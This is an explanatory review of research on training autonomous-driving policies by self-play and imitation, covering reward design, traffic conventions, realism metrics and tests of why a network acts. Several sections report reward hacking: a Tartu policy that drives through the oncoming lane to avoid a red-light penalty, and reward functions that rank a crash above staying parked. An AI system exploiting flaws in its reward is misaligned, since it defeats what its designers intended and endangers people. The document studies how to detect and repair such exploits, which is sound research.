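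Adding penalties for speeding, discomfort and close approaches to the progress reward, weighted as in nuPlan's own score, and doubling the training data raised the score in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1. In preliminary tests in CARLA, this additive reward again produced cars that did not drive. It caused less trouble in nuPlan because each scene starts at the recorded driver's speed, so the car is already moving when the policy takes over.

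### A self-play policy on the map of Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained in PufferDrive, a fast open simulator, on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. As in Gigaflow, each simulated road user had random reward weights. The rewards covered waypoints, collisions, red lights, comfort and position in the lane.

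Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters, a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, for 8 to 10 days each on one graphics processor. Both scored far below Gigaflow's policy in CARLA. The Transformer, which was better at completing routes than the other network, had driven for the equivalent of 57 years. They then set all the penalty weights to their maximum and watched this network's failures one by one.

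Of the 110 red-light violations inspected, about 84% came from a mismatch in definitions. The car crossed the stop line legally, but the light changed before it had fully entered the junction, which CARLA counts as a violation and the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the policy had found a loophole. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized any car that touched it, so the policy drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane.

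The policy gained from this because of how the penalties were weighted. It lost at most 1 point for crossing a red line, and at most 0.025 points per step of a tenth of a second for facing the wrong way. On those two terms alone, a detour of less than four seconds lost fewer points than crossing the line. CaRL's reward closes this loophole in two ways: progress in an oncoming lane earns nothing, and a car runs a red light by entering the junction, wherever it crosses the line. Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights in the same tests, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its lights and penalties worked in much the same way as the ones exploited here. They have no explanation for the difference.

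The reward had no penalty for running stop signs because the map stored them and the far more common yield signs as one kind of line, and the team did not want the car to halt at every one. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62% happened when there was nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a danger, which is what stop signs are meant to prevent. A cautious human might well drive through an empty junction without stopping too, but the law requires a stop.

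Sisask and colleagues also built scenes on the Tartu map to test which traffic rules the policy had learned without being rewarded for following them. In 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, timed so that they would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, which is not clearly different from 50% with so few scenes. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the result in only one scene, so the cars were apparently using position and speed to decide which went first. This arbitrary convention worked because both cars were driven by copies of the same network.

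At pedestrian crossings the policy behaved inconsistently. It stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, though a pedestrian may not feel that a car passing just behind them has yielded. In training, pedestrians followed fixed paths and never hesitated or jumped back, so the policy could treat them as moving obstacles with a predictable gap behind them.

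One rule that did emerge reliably was to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. For left turns, however, it changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand.

### How far the reward weights control the driving

Sisask and colleagues also used the last tenth of the Transformer's training to measure how well the reward weights control the driving. Cars with a very low penalty weight for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no further difference. The researchers suspect that cars gain little from touching the edge except when the weight is very low.

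Another reason the collision weight had a limited effect is that a careful simulated driver could do little about a careless one. Both cars had a weight below 0.1 in 1% of all pairs and 8% of collisions. But in 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a weight below 0.1, and the other car's weight made little difference. The lane-position setting worked almost exactly as intended. Cars drove close to the offset from the lane centre that the reward specified, up to about 30 centimetres.

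Reward weights can thus reliably set where in the lane a car drives, but increasing a penalty does not reliably reduce collisions. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found something similar with three styles of one policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. In traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

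### Impossible cornering and familiar neighbours

A policy also exploits unrealistic physics in its simulator. In early runs, the Tartu cars took sharp bends faster than real tyres could manage. Sisask and colleagues added a friction limit, drawn at random for each vehicle and hidden from the policy, so that a car entering a bend too fast runs wide. On a bend with a 20-metre radius, the most slippery setting allows about 42 km/h. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10% either way. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond less directly.

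A self-play policy can also come to depend on the cooperation of the simulator's other drivers. Sisask and colleagues list this among their policy's main faults. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved, because the policy had trained with copies of itself, which would have helped resolve the standoff. Three of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

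Distelzweig and colleagues measured the dependence directly. They trained a policy in self-play on a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, then tested it among different kinds of traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions of the self-play policy |
|---|---|
| Copies of the same policy | 0.5% |
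| Separate policy, aggressive style | 0.9% |
| Separate policy, cautious style | 5.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 4.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% |

Log replay inflates the last figure but does not fully explain it. The rule-based PDM-Closed had at-fault collisions in only 3.1% of the same replayed scenes, though partly because it held back, reaching its goal in 21% of scenes against 64% for the self-play policy. The result for cautious traffic suggests that the self-play policy does not rely only on other drivers giving way, because cautious drivers should then have been the easiest to deal with. It also seems to rely on other vehicles moving as briskly as its copies do.

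### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for finding faults in them. They dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the learner for correctly optimizing a flawed reward.

One way to test a reward is to check whether it ranks two drives as any sensible person would. Crashing halfway through a drive is worse than staying parked. Knox and colleagues could calculate the total reward for both outcomes in nine of the papers, and in seven of those the crash scored higher.

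Another check is to work out how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a successful 10 km trip is worth 1 point, staying parked 0, and a crash halfway −C. Driving and staying parked then score equally when there are C successful trips per crash, or roughly 10 × C km per crash. The US average is about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, so C would have to be around 83,000 for driving to outscore staying parked only when the policy is safer than that average. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would outscore staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this standard does not apply.

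One argument for a small penalty is that a huge one teaches an unskilled policy never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this problem and propose either starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive.

CaRL's reward appeared four years later and also fails the parked-car check. A crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car scores zero. CaRL also rewards progress in proportion to distance, a design that Knox and colleagues criticize with the example of a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway. That taxi gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most people would prefer the second. These failures matter less than they seem because nobody uses CaRL's reward to decide whether a car should set off. Training depends on how the reward ranks different ways of driving.

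The low crash penalty can also distort that ranking. Suppose a car earns 0.05 points per step, so its discounted future reward is 5 points. Waiting two seconds for a larger gap reduces this to 4.1. Going now with a crash probability q gives an expected 5(1 − q) − q, which is more than 4.1 for any q below 15%. The soft penalty for a predicted collision prevents the car from taking such risks by halving the reward for 50 seconds, which makes waiting better than going now. Safety at the junction therefore depends on whether a one-second forecast, which assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed, predicts the collision.

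Knox and colleagues also object to how researchers design their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical sequence. A large reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed, so the team reduced that reward. The cars then learned to avoid crashing by changing lanes endlessly, so the team added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. Knox and colleagues probably found no catastrophic loopholes in the published work because the designers had already patched the ones they saw. The patches suit the tests in which the faults appeared, and their effects elsewhere are unknown.

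Many patches also reward a way of driving instead of a result. Thirteen of the 19 papers did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the lane centre or penalizing every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes only, but a large penalty for using the oncoming lane, which is also a rule about how to drive, would have closed the Tartu policy's loophole at the red light.

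### Scale, better rewards or human data

Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger networks for longer. Gigaflow's low rate of red-light violations supports this, since its reward was apparently similar and its network and training run were much larger. But more training helps only if the unwanted behaviour comes from too little training. If a loophole is the best way to earn the reward, a better-trained policy should find it more reliably. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their policies for 100 billion steps and checked them along the way. Collisions between copies of the same policy stayed near zero, while collisions with Intelligent Driver Model traffic stayed about ten times higher and did not steadily fall. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap. They credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing it, though this took an enormous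 amount of simulation.

Extra training can also focus on the failures. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from a self-play policy whose remaining failures were mostly timeouts, in which the car kept yielding or got stuck in a deadlock. The method goes back to a moment before the failure and reruns the same policy with different reward weights, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry succeeds, and succeeds again with new random draws, the policy is trained to drive that way under its normal weights. This took 1 billion steps, 1% of the original training, and gave the best scores on Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark in all eight kinds of traffic. A retry is rejected if another vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it otherwise would not have, or does so earlier. A retry that forces another driver to brake hard would pass this check, so the method could reinforce the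 policy's reliance on other drivers' reactions.

The most direct way to close a known loophole is to improve the reward. Sisask and colleagues propose extra penalties for running a red light and for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Neither proposal helps with behaviour that nobody can define. The Tartu team, for example, has not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line.

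People can often recognize when a driving policy is exploiting a loophole in its reward, even if they cannot write a formula for that behaviour. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a person compares drives by the policy trained on the flawed reward with drives by a reference policy, and the method lowers the reward only for the steps that had wrongly received a high one. This should need far fewer judgments than learning a reward from scratch, but it can repair only the faults that show up in the drives people see. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned reward without knowing the true one.

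Recordings of human driving can supply conventions that a reward leaves out. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They regularized self-play with 30 minutes of human driving, which cut at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%.

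## Comparisons with human drivers: do the policies fit into traffic?

A policy can avoid collisions and still be hard to share a road with. It may wait when another driver waves it through, or take gaps so small that the car behind has to brake. People coordinate in traffic because they share conventions about who goes first and how much room to leave. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn these conventions only from its reward and from the simulated drivers in training. A policy trained by imitation learning copies them from recordings of human drivers, along with the drivers' other habits.

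### Several conventions can work

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, one from the left and one from the right. Either can go first, as long as both drivers follow the same rule. If copies of a policy have all learned to let the car on the left go first, they never crash with each other there. But if people let the car on the right go first, every such meeting between the policy and a person goes wrong. Both cars go and collide when the policy arrives from the left, and both wait when it arrives from the right.

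Cornelisse and colleagues point out that this problem does not arise in contests such as chess, where self-play can produce strong play against any opponent. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, self-play has produced players that do well with copies of themselves and badly with people. Driving is closer to these games, because each driver has a destination but also depends on what the others expect. In Sisask and colleagues' tests on the Tartu map, self-play cars on the main road gave way in 59% of scenes without colliding. They had a convention that worked among themselves but is not in any highway code.

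### Measuring fit without people

Most studies use recorded traffic as a stand-in for human drivers. A recorded path reflects the conventions of the people who were interacting. If the oncoming driver in the recording expected the turning car to wait, there will be no gap for a policy that turns without waiting. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) object in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that replayed cars cannot test an interaction, and that simple models such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) misrepresent how people drive. Neither replayed nor simulated traffic shows how a person would feel about the encounter.

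Because log replay exaggerates collisions, researchers also count at-fault ones. Cornelisse and colleagues blame the policy only if the other vehicle was in front of it and the policy's car was moving towards that vehicle. Under this rule, the policy is not at fault even when it cuts in just ahead of a lorry and the replayed lorry hits it from behind. On a real road the lorry driver would probably brake hard, and the cut-in would appear in neither count.

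The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition for simulated road users, measures resemblance to human driving instead. A model drives the road users in a recorded scene for eight seconds, 32 times over. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes how the score then estimates the likelihood of what the real drivers did. In simplified form, it is

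$$\text{realism} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\, m_{ij}$$

where N is the number of scenes, $w_j$ is the weight of measurement j, and $m_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is the likelihood of the recorded value in scene i, judging by the 32 runs. If a driver was doing 8 metres per second, the model gains when many of its runs have speeds near 8. Four measurements describe the motion itself (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning). Three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and two describe position relative to the road edge. The 2025 version adds red-light running with a weight of 0.05, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025).

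The scale needs reference points. Distelzweig and colleagues computed the score for several ways of driving the vehicles in their 1,000 interactive scenes:

| Who drives the vehicles | Realism | Motion part | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded drivers | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| SMART, an imitation model | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Self-play with a simple reward | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
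| Random actions | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

Recorded human driving scores only 0.80 and random driving scores 0.41, so a difference of 0.05 covers about an eighth of the usable range. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 challenge. Self-play trails human drivers most on speed and acceleration and less on interaction, so a low score may come from odd acceleration rather than from misjudging whose turn it is to go.

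A high score does not mean that a policy drives well. When Distelzweig and colleagues let SMART control the ego vehicle, it left the road more often than any of the other planners they tested. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) shows a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated driver went straight on, staying on the road but still getting a low map score. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to leave the road or hit something, a model that repeats the error scores higher. The official score also covers only some of the road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds measures of abnormal behaviour among all the moving ones. Eight seconds is also too short to tell a polite pause from a standoff.

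### Spiced self-play: 30 minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues studied how much human driving data a self-play policy needs to become compatible with people. They call their method spiced self-play because a little human data changes the result. Their simulated scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each vehicle starts where a recorded vehicle started and has to reach the place where that vehicle ended up. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has no terms for comfort, lane use or courtesy.

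Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers fit a behaviour clone to 200 nine-second recordings, which makes 30 minutes. They use only the paths of Waymo's own vehicle, which an expert was driving by hand. The paths of surrounding vehicles contain more sensor noise, and nobody can vouch for how well their drivers drove. In the second stage they freeze the clone and train a new policy from scratch in self-play, minimising

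$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ is the usual proximal policy optimization loss, $\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the frozen clone, and λ is 0.075. The average is over situations that the new policy reaches, so the penalty also applies in situations that no recording contains. Training runs for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

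The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, with all other road users replayed from recordings. Their imitation baseline was a small version of SMART with some closed-loop fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of scenes with each kind of failure.

| Human driving used | Method | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
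| 10 minutes | Spiced self-play | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | Spiced self-play | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | Spiced self-play | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | Spiced self-play | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 30 minutes | Imitation (SMART) | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| 52 days | Imitation (SMART) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell to a third of the rate for plain self-play and to less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on 52 days of data. Almost all of the policy's skill comes from simulated experience, and the clone trained on the 30 minutes mainly makes it drive more like a human. Among replayed drivers, the clone alone reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, against 97% for the policy trained with it.

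The policy with 30 minutes of human data, however, left the road in 1.4% of scenes, more than twice as often as plain self-play. If no scene had both a collision and a departure from the road, the total failure rate was 3.4% with the human data and 3.3% without it. The total improved only with three hours of data or more. Collisions not counted as the policy's fault under the rule rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. One likely reason is that the spiced policy drives more slowly and so spends longer among replayed cars that cannot brake for it.

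Ten minutes of human driving data was too little. The clone trained on it predicted new recordings much worse than the clone trained on 30 minutes, and the resulting policy had more collisions in total than a policy trained by self-play with no human data.

The spiced policy's at-fault crashes were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated the change in velocity at impact, a strong predictor of injury. It exceeded 15 miles per hour in 23.3% of the plain policy's at-fault collisions and 2.0% of the spiced policy's. The second figure is uncertain because it represents about one crash out of 62, but the spiced policy's largest impact was half as severe as the plain policy's.

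Much of the improvement seems to come from pace. The plain policy reached its goal in 3.8 seconds on average and the spiced policy in 6.4 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a goal is worth 0.68 points after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4. The reward alone therefore favours hurrying, whereas a human driver wants to arrive on time, not as soon as physically possible. Plain self-play was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, and spiced self-play 5.6 metres. In the researchers' videos, the spiced cars also leave longer gaps, cut in less and yield more at junctions. Spiced self-play scored 0.725 for realism, compared with 0.680 for plain self-play and 0.755 for the imitation model.

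It is uncertain how far this carries over to people. In the 200 scenes where the recorded vehicle's path crossed the most others, spiced self-play with 30 minutes of data had at-fault collisions with replayed traffic in 2.6% of runs, against 4.9% for plain self-play. The imitation model trained on 52 days of data had 2.7%, so the spiced policy had almost none of its earlier lead over imitation on this measure. Among IDM cars, which react to other vehicles as replayed traffic does not, the rate was 3.8% for plain self-play, 2.8% for spiced self-play with 30 minutes of data, and 3.6% with three hours. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the 30-minute policy's one-point lead over plain self-play is suggestive, while the three-hour policy's 0.2-point lead could easily be chance.

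A further experiment shows that a policy can do well in tests against replayed traffic by learning to avoid cars that never respond, without learning to negotiate with other drivers. When the researchers trained policies directly against replayed drivers, at-fault collisions with those drivers fell to 0.2–0.3%, lower than for any spiced policy. The same policies did worse among copies of themselves, at 0.8–1.2%.

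The 30-minute figure also counts only the demonstrations. The starting positions and destinations came from 50,000 recorded scenes, about 125 hours of traffic. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to 14%. Such data are easier to collect than demonstrations, but they still record where real people were and where they went.

### A large imitation model as the guide

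Chang and colleagues had earlier tried a much stronger source of human behaviour. SPACeR uses a model of the SMART family, trained on the Waymo recordings and fine-tuned in closed loop, as its reference. The reference sees the whole scene, while the policy in training sees only what is near its own vehicle. The method uses the reference twice, in the reward and in a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

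The α term rewards the policy for each action to which the reference assigns a high probability. The β term compares the policy with the reference across all available actions.

SPACeR's penalty takes the two policies in the opposite order from the penalty in spiced self-play. If people at some junction go half the time and wait half the time, while the policy goes 99% of the time, the spiced penalty is 1.61 and SPACeR's is 0.64. If people squeeze through a gap 1% of the time and the policy does so half the time, the two values swap. Spiced self-play thus discourages a policy from dropping things that people commonly do, while SPACeR discourages it more strongly from doing things that people rarely do. SPACeR's order looks more suitable for preventing a car from forcing its way in, but neither study compared the two directly.

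On Waymo's validation scenes, plain self-play scored 0.710 for realism, and self-play with a penalty towards an ordinary behaviour clone scored 0.716. SPACeR scored 0.741, between a SMART model at 0.720 and the fine-tuned reference model at 0.766. Its policy has about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the reference model, and simulates roughly ten times as many scenes per second. These scores are not comparable with spiced self-play's 0.725, because the simulators, test scenes and amounts of training differ. Chang and colleagues trained SPACeR for 1 billion steps, while spiced self-play used 20 billion. In their main experiment they also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, and Cornelisse and colleagues object that this mixes extra human data into the result.

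Rewarding likely actions did little by itself. Combined with a goal reward but no penalty, it gave a realism score of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 from the task reward alone. The penalty combined with the goal reward gave 0.73. Chang and colleagues suggest that human drivers have several reasonable options at once, so rewarding the most likely one reduces variety. Once the penalty was in place, they could remove the reward for reaching a destination, which also removed the incentive to rush.

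Chang and colleagues found that the quality of the reference had surprisingly little effect on the policy's realism. A tiny reference with a realism score of 0.64 produced a policy that scored 0.73, and larger references produced policies with similar scores. Cornelisse and colleagues also found that realism stopped improving beyond 30 minutes of data, but they suspect that the quality of their cloned policy was the limit. Chang and colleagues' result makes that explanation less likely, though fine-tuning the reference in closed loop helped somewhat.

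Chang and colleagues also used SPACeR's drivers as traffic for testing 38 other planners. The planners' log-replay scores correlated less with their scores in this traffic than with their scores in the reference model's traffic. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that their drivers react more realistically. Random traffic would also lower the correlation, so this evidence needs support from tests against people.

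### A new city without local recordings

Driving conventions differ between cities, and recording human drivers in each new one is slow and expensive. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the difference a policy can learn from the new city's map. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from recordings in one city, then trains it by self-play on the map of another, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. Apart from the map, it needs only rough facts such as speed limits and traffic density.

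They tested the move from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road. The Boston clone reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenes, and a clone trained on 3,200 local scenes (eight hours of recordings) did so in 55%. NOMAD reached 87–94%, depending on the stage of training, and scored 0.757–0.770 for realism, against 0.701 for the local clone. Self-play without any clone nearly always reached the goal but drove less like people do. Adding the Singapore recordings improved NOMAD only modestly, and the same training on Boston's streets carried over poorly to Singapore.

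Most of the gain came from leaving the road less often. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while those that involved a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. That fits the idea that much of what a policy must adapt to in a new city is the road geometry. But the policy controlled every moving vehicle in these tests, so the results show that copies of it can drive together in Singapore, not how they would drive among people there. Wang and colleagues say that a map does not capture local driving culture, and that the realism score doesn't directly measure signals, horns or courteous gestures.

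Imitation picks up such customs without explicit rules where they show in the movements. The Singapore clone learned to keep left from recordings alone, but it also kept left in Boston, where the law requires cars to keep right. In one scene, a car under its control drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. Nothing in the clone's objective distinguished between the two cities' traffic rules. NOMAD's cars kept right in the same scene because they had practised on the Boston map.

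The same mechanism applies to illegal local habits. If most drivers in the recordings roll through an empty stop sign, a clone that stops has a higher training error than one that rolls through. A realism score has the same bias, because a model scores higher by running a red light when the recorded driver ran it. Engineers can choose whom to record, as Cornelisse and colleagues did when they used only Waymo's expert drivers. Those drivers may obey the law more often than the public does, but a policy trained on them learns professional drivers' habits and may miss some local ones.

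### Studies with drivers and passengers

A few recent experiments have put people in the simulator. Scarì and colleagues found that earlier tests of controllers designed for interaction often used few participants and few encounters, while studies of how people respond to automated cars mostly used pre-programmed cars. They ran a motorway merging test in a driving simulator, where the other vehicle was driven by either another participant or a well-known controller that predicts how a human will respond and plans accordingly. They measured merging success, perceived safety, mental workload and ratings such as how aggressive or predictable the other car seemed. They report that using all four measures revealed important differences in how drivers experienced the automated car.

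Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed a virtual-reality experiment with 50 licensed drivers in New York. Each drove through a four-way junction with yield signs as an automated car arrived at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. Counting the trials in which the automated car entered first shows how differently the encounters went:

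| Automated car | Entered first, all trials | Entered first when the human had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 185 of 195 (95%) | 70 of 74 (95%) |
| Trained on human encounters | 84 of 200 (42%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| Always yields | 48 of 199 (24%) | 14 of 75 (19%) |

The car that always yielded still went first about a quarter of the time, because some people waited for it anyway. The human-trained car went first more often than that when it had no right of way. It may have learned to go out of turn as people do, but the gap is nine trials, small enough to be chance. When the car did have right of way, it went first in 55% of trials, so it followed the rule only loosely, as did the people it met.

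Broaddus and colleagues then fitted a linear model for each kind of encounter to predict the driver's acceleration from both vehicles' positions over the previous three seconds, with a half-second reaction delay. In one layout, drivers braked near the human-trained car or the yielding car when that car crossed first. Near the car that never yielded, they accelerated, expecting it to be gone by the time they arrived. Where neither vehicle clearly had priority and the yielding car ended up crossing first, drivers began to accelerate, then braked and waited. A car that yields can thus be harder to predict than one that never does, and can prompt a false start. The experiment did not test a full cloned policy, because the human-trained network decided only when to go and a version of IDM controlled the speed.

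Another way to involve people is to ask whether they can tell a driving policy from a human driver. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a participant drove straight ahead in a simulator while another car turned left across their path. Either a second person or a decision model built on a large language model controlled that car. The participant guessed which it was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that their model came quite close to human drivers. Passing for human is little evidence of courtesy, though, because some human drivers cut others off.

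People also judge a car by whether its driving style suits them. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) adapts end-to-end policies to a particular person's driving style. In its preference study with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalised driving to a baseline on one route and 72% on another. The method scored 0.706 on the paper's measure of style matching, compared with 0.681 for plain behaviour cloning and 0.659 for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The study did not include the opinions of drivers behind the car, who may be annoyed by a style that the person inside likes.

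None of these four studies tests a cloned policy and a reinforcement learning policy with the same people. Cornelisse and colleagues have published their code, so another team could run such a test by training their policy with and without the 30 minutes of human driving and having volunteers encounter both versions at a simulated junction.

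## Tests on the network itself: finding out why a policy acted

A volunteer at a simulated junction can report that a car gave way, but not why. Two policies may both brake in every test with a cyclist, one because of the cyclist and the other because the car ahead is slowing down. They will behave differently the first time a cyclist appears with no car ahead. To confirm why a policy acts, researchers must be able to predict such differences. They test a prediction by changing one thing in the scene and running the network again.

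Someone asking why a policy acted may want to know which inputs changed the action, what forecast of events can be read out of the network, or what objective would explain the policy's choices in new situations as well as familiar ones.

### Gigaflow's probes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran tests of the first two kinds on Gigaflow's self-play policy. Because the policy receives nearby road users as a list, a researcher can delete one entry and leave the rest of the scene intact. The team removed road users one at a time and measured how much the probabilities of the policy's actions changed. Their measure was the mutual information between the action and the road user's presence. If presence and absence count as equally likely, this is

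$$I = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where p is the set of action probabilities with the road user there, q is the set without, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the policy brakes with probability 0.9 when a pedestrian is present and 0.1 when the pedestrian is gone, I is about 0.53 bits. If nothing changes, I is zero.

They also recorded how much each road user lowered the value network's estimate of future reward. The two measures sometimes highlighted different road users. A car speeding towards a queue at a red light lowers the value estimate because a crash may follow, but it may not change the action if the policy can do nothing about it. A car parked a few metres away in a car park can have no effect on either network.

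The team mapped the value estimate by placing the driver at every point on a stretch of road, facing along the nearest lane. The value was lower when the driver took a sharp corner at a higher speed. A stationary driver had a low value just in front of a vehicle moving at 36 km/h. For faster drivers, the low-value area moved behind the vehicle, where they would run into it.

In another test, the policy had a clear road to a goal about 20 seconds away. When the team put an obstruction 156 metres ahead, the policy took a different route, and its value estimates along the road changed too. At 36 km/h the car would have reached the obstruction in about 16 seconds. With Gigaflow's discount factor, a penalty that far ahead keeps about 95% of its weight, so training could teach the policy to plan for it. The team also varied a neighbouring vehicle's scripted behaviour. The policy turned left when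 an oncoming car yielded and waited when it did not. It also briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater.

Because everything else stayed the same, these changes in behaviour must come from what the researchers altered. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on recordings, which a policy can earn by copying its own past motion. In Sisask and colleagues' test on the Tartu map, hiding the stop lines changed almost nothing, which shows by the same logic that this input mattered little.

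The paper illustrates its removal tests with two scenes, so the results show what the networks can respond to, but not how often they respond correctly. Removing one road user at a time also misses causes that duplicate each other. If two pedestrians stand side by side and either alone would make the car brake, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Testing pairs would catch this, but 150 road users would require testing 11,175 pairs.

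The value network is also only indirect evidence of why the policy acted. The policy can drive the car without it. Its output is a single number, which does not distinguish a likely collision from a likely red-light penalty. It learned to predict outcomes in traffic made up of copies of the same policy, so it may assign a high value to entering a tight gap because a copy would brake, although a human driver might not.

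### What the policy is aiming at

Engineers can compare the behaviour of a policy trained on a reward with its written objective. Gigaflow makes this easier because the reward weights are inputs to the network. When the team lowered the weight on the red-light penalty, the policy became more likely to run red lights, which is direct evidence that the penalty affects its choices.

However, the written objective describes what training rewarded, and the policy may have learned something else that merely coincided with it. The Tartu policy, for example, learned to avoid touching the line at a red light, which coincided with stopping until it could drive around the end of the line. Reading the reward formula helps an engineer guess where the two might differ, but only a test can show what the policy learned.

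A cloned policy is trained to match the recorded drivers, and its objective has no terms for collisions, traffic law or arriving on time. Engineers can fit a value network to the clone afterwards by running it in a simulator and scoring the results, but they have to choose the reward themselves. The value network then predicts how well the clone does by the engineers' standard, which may be unrelated to what the clone learned.

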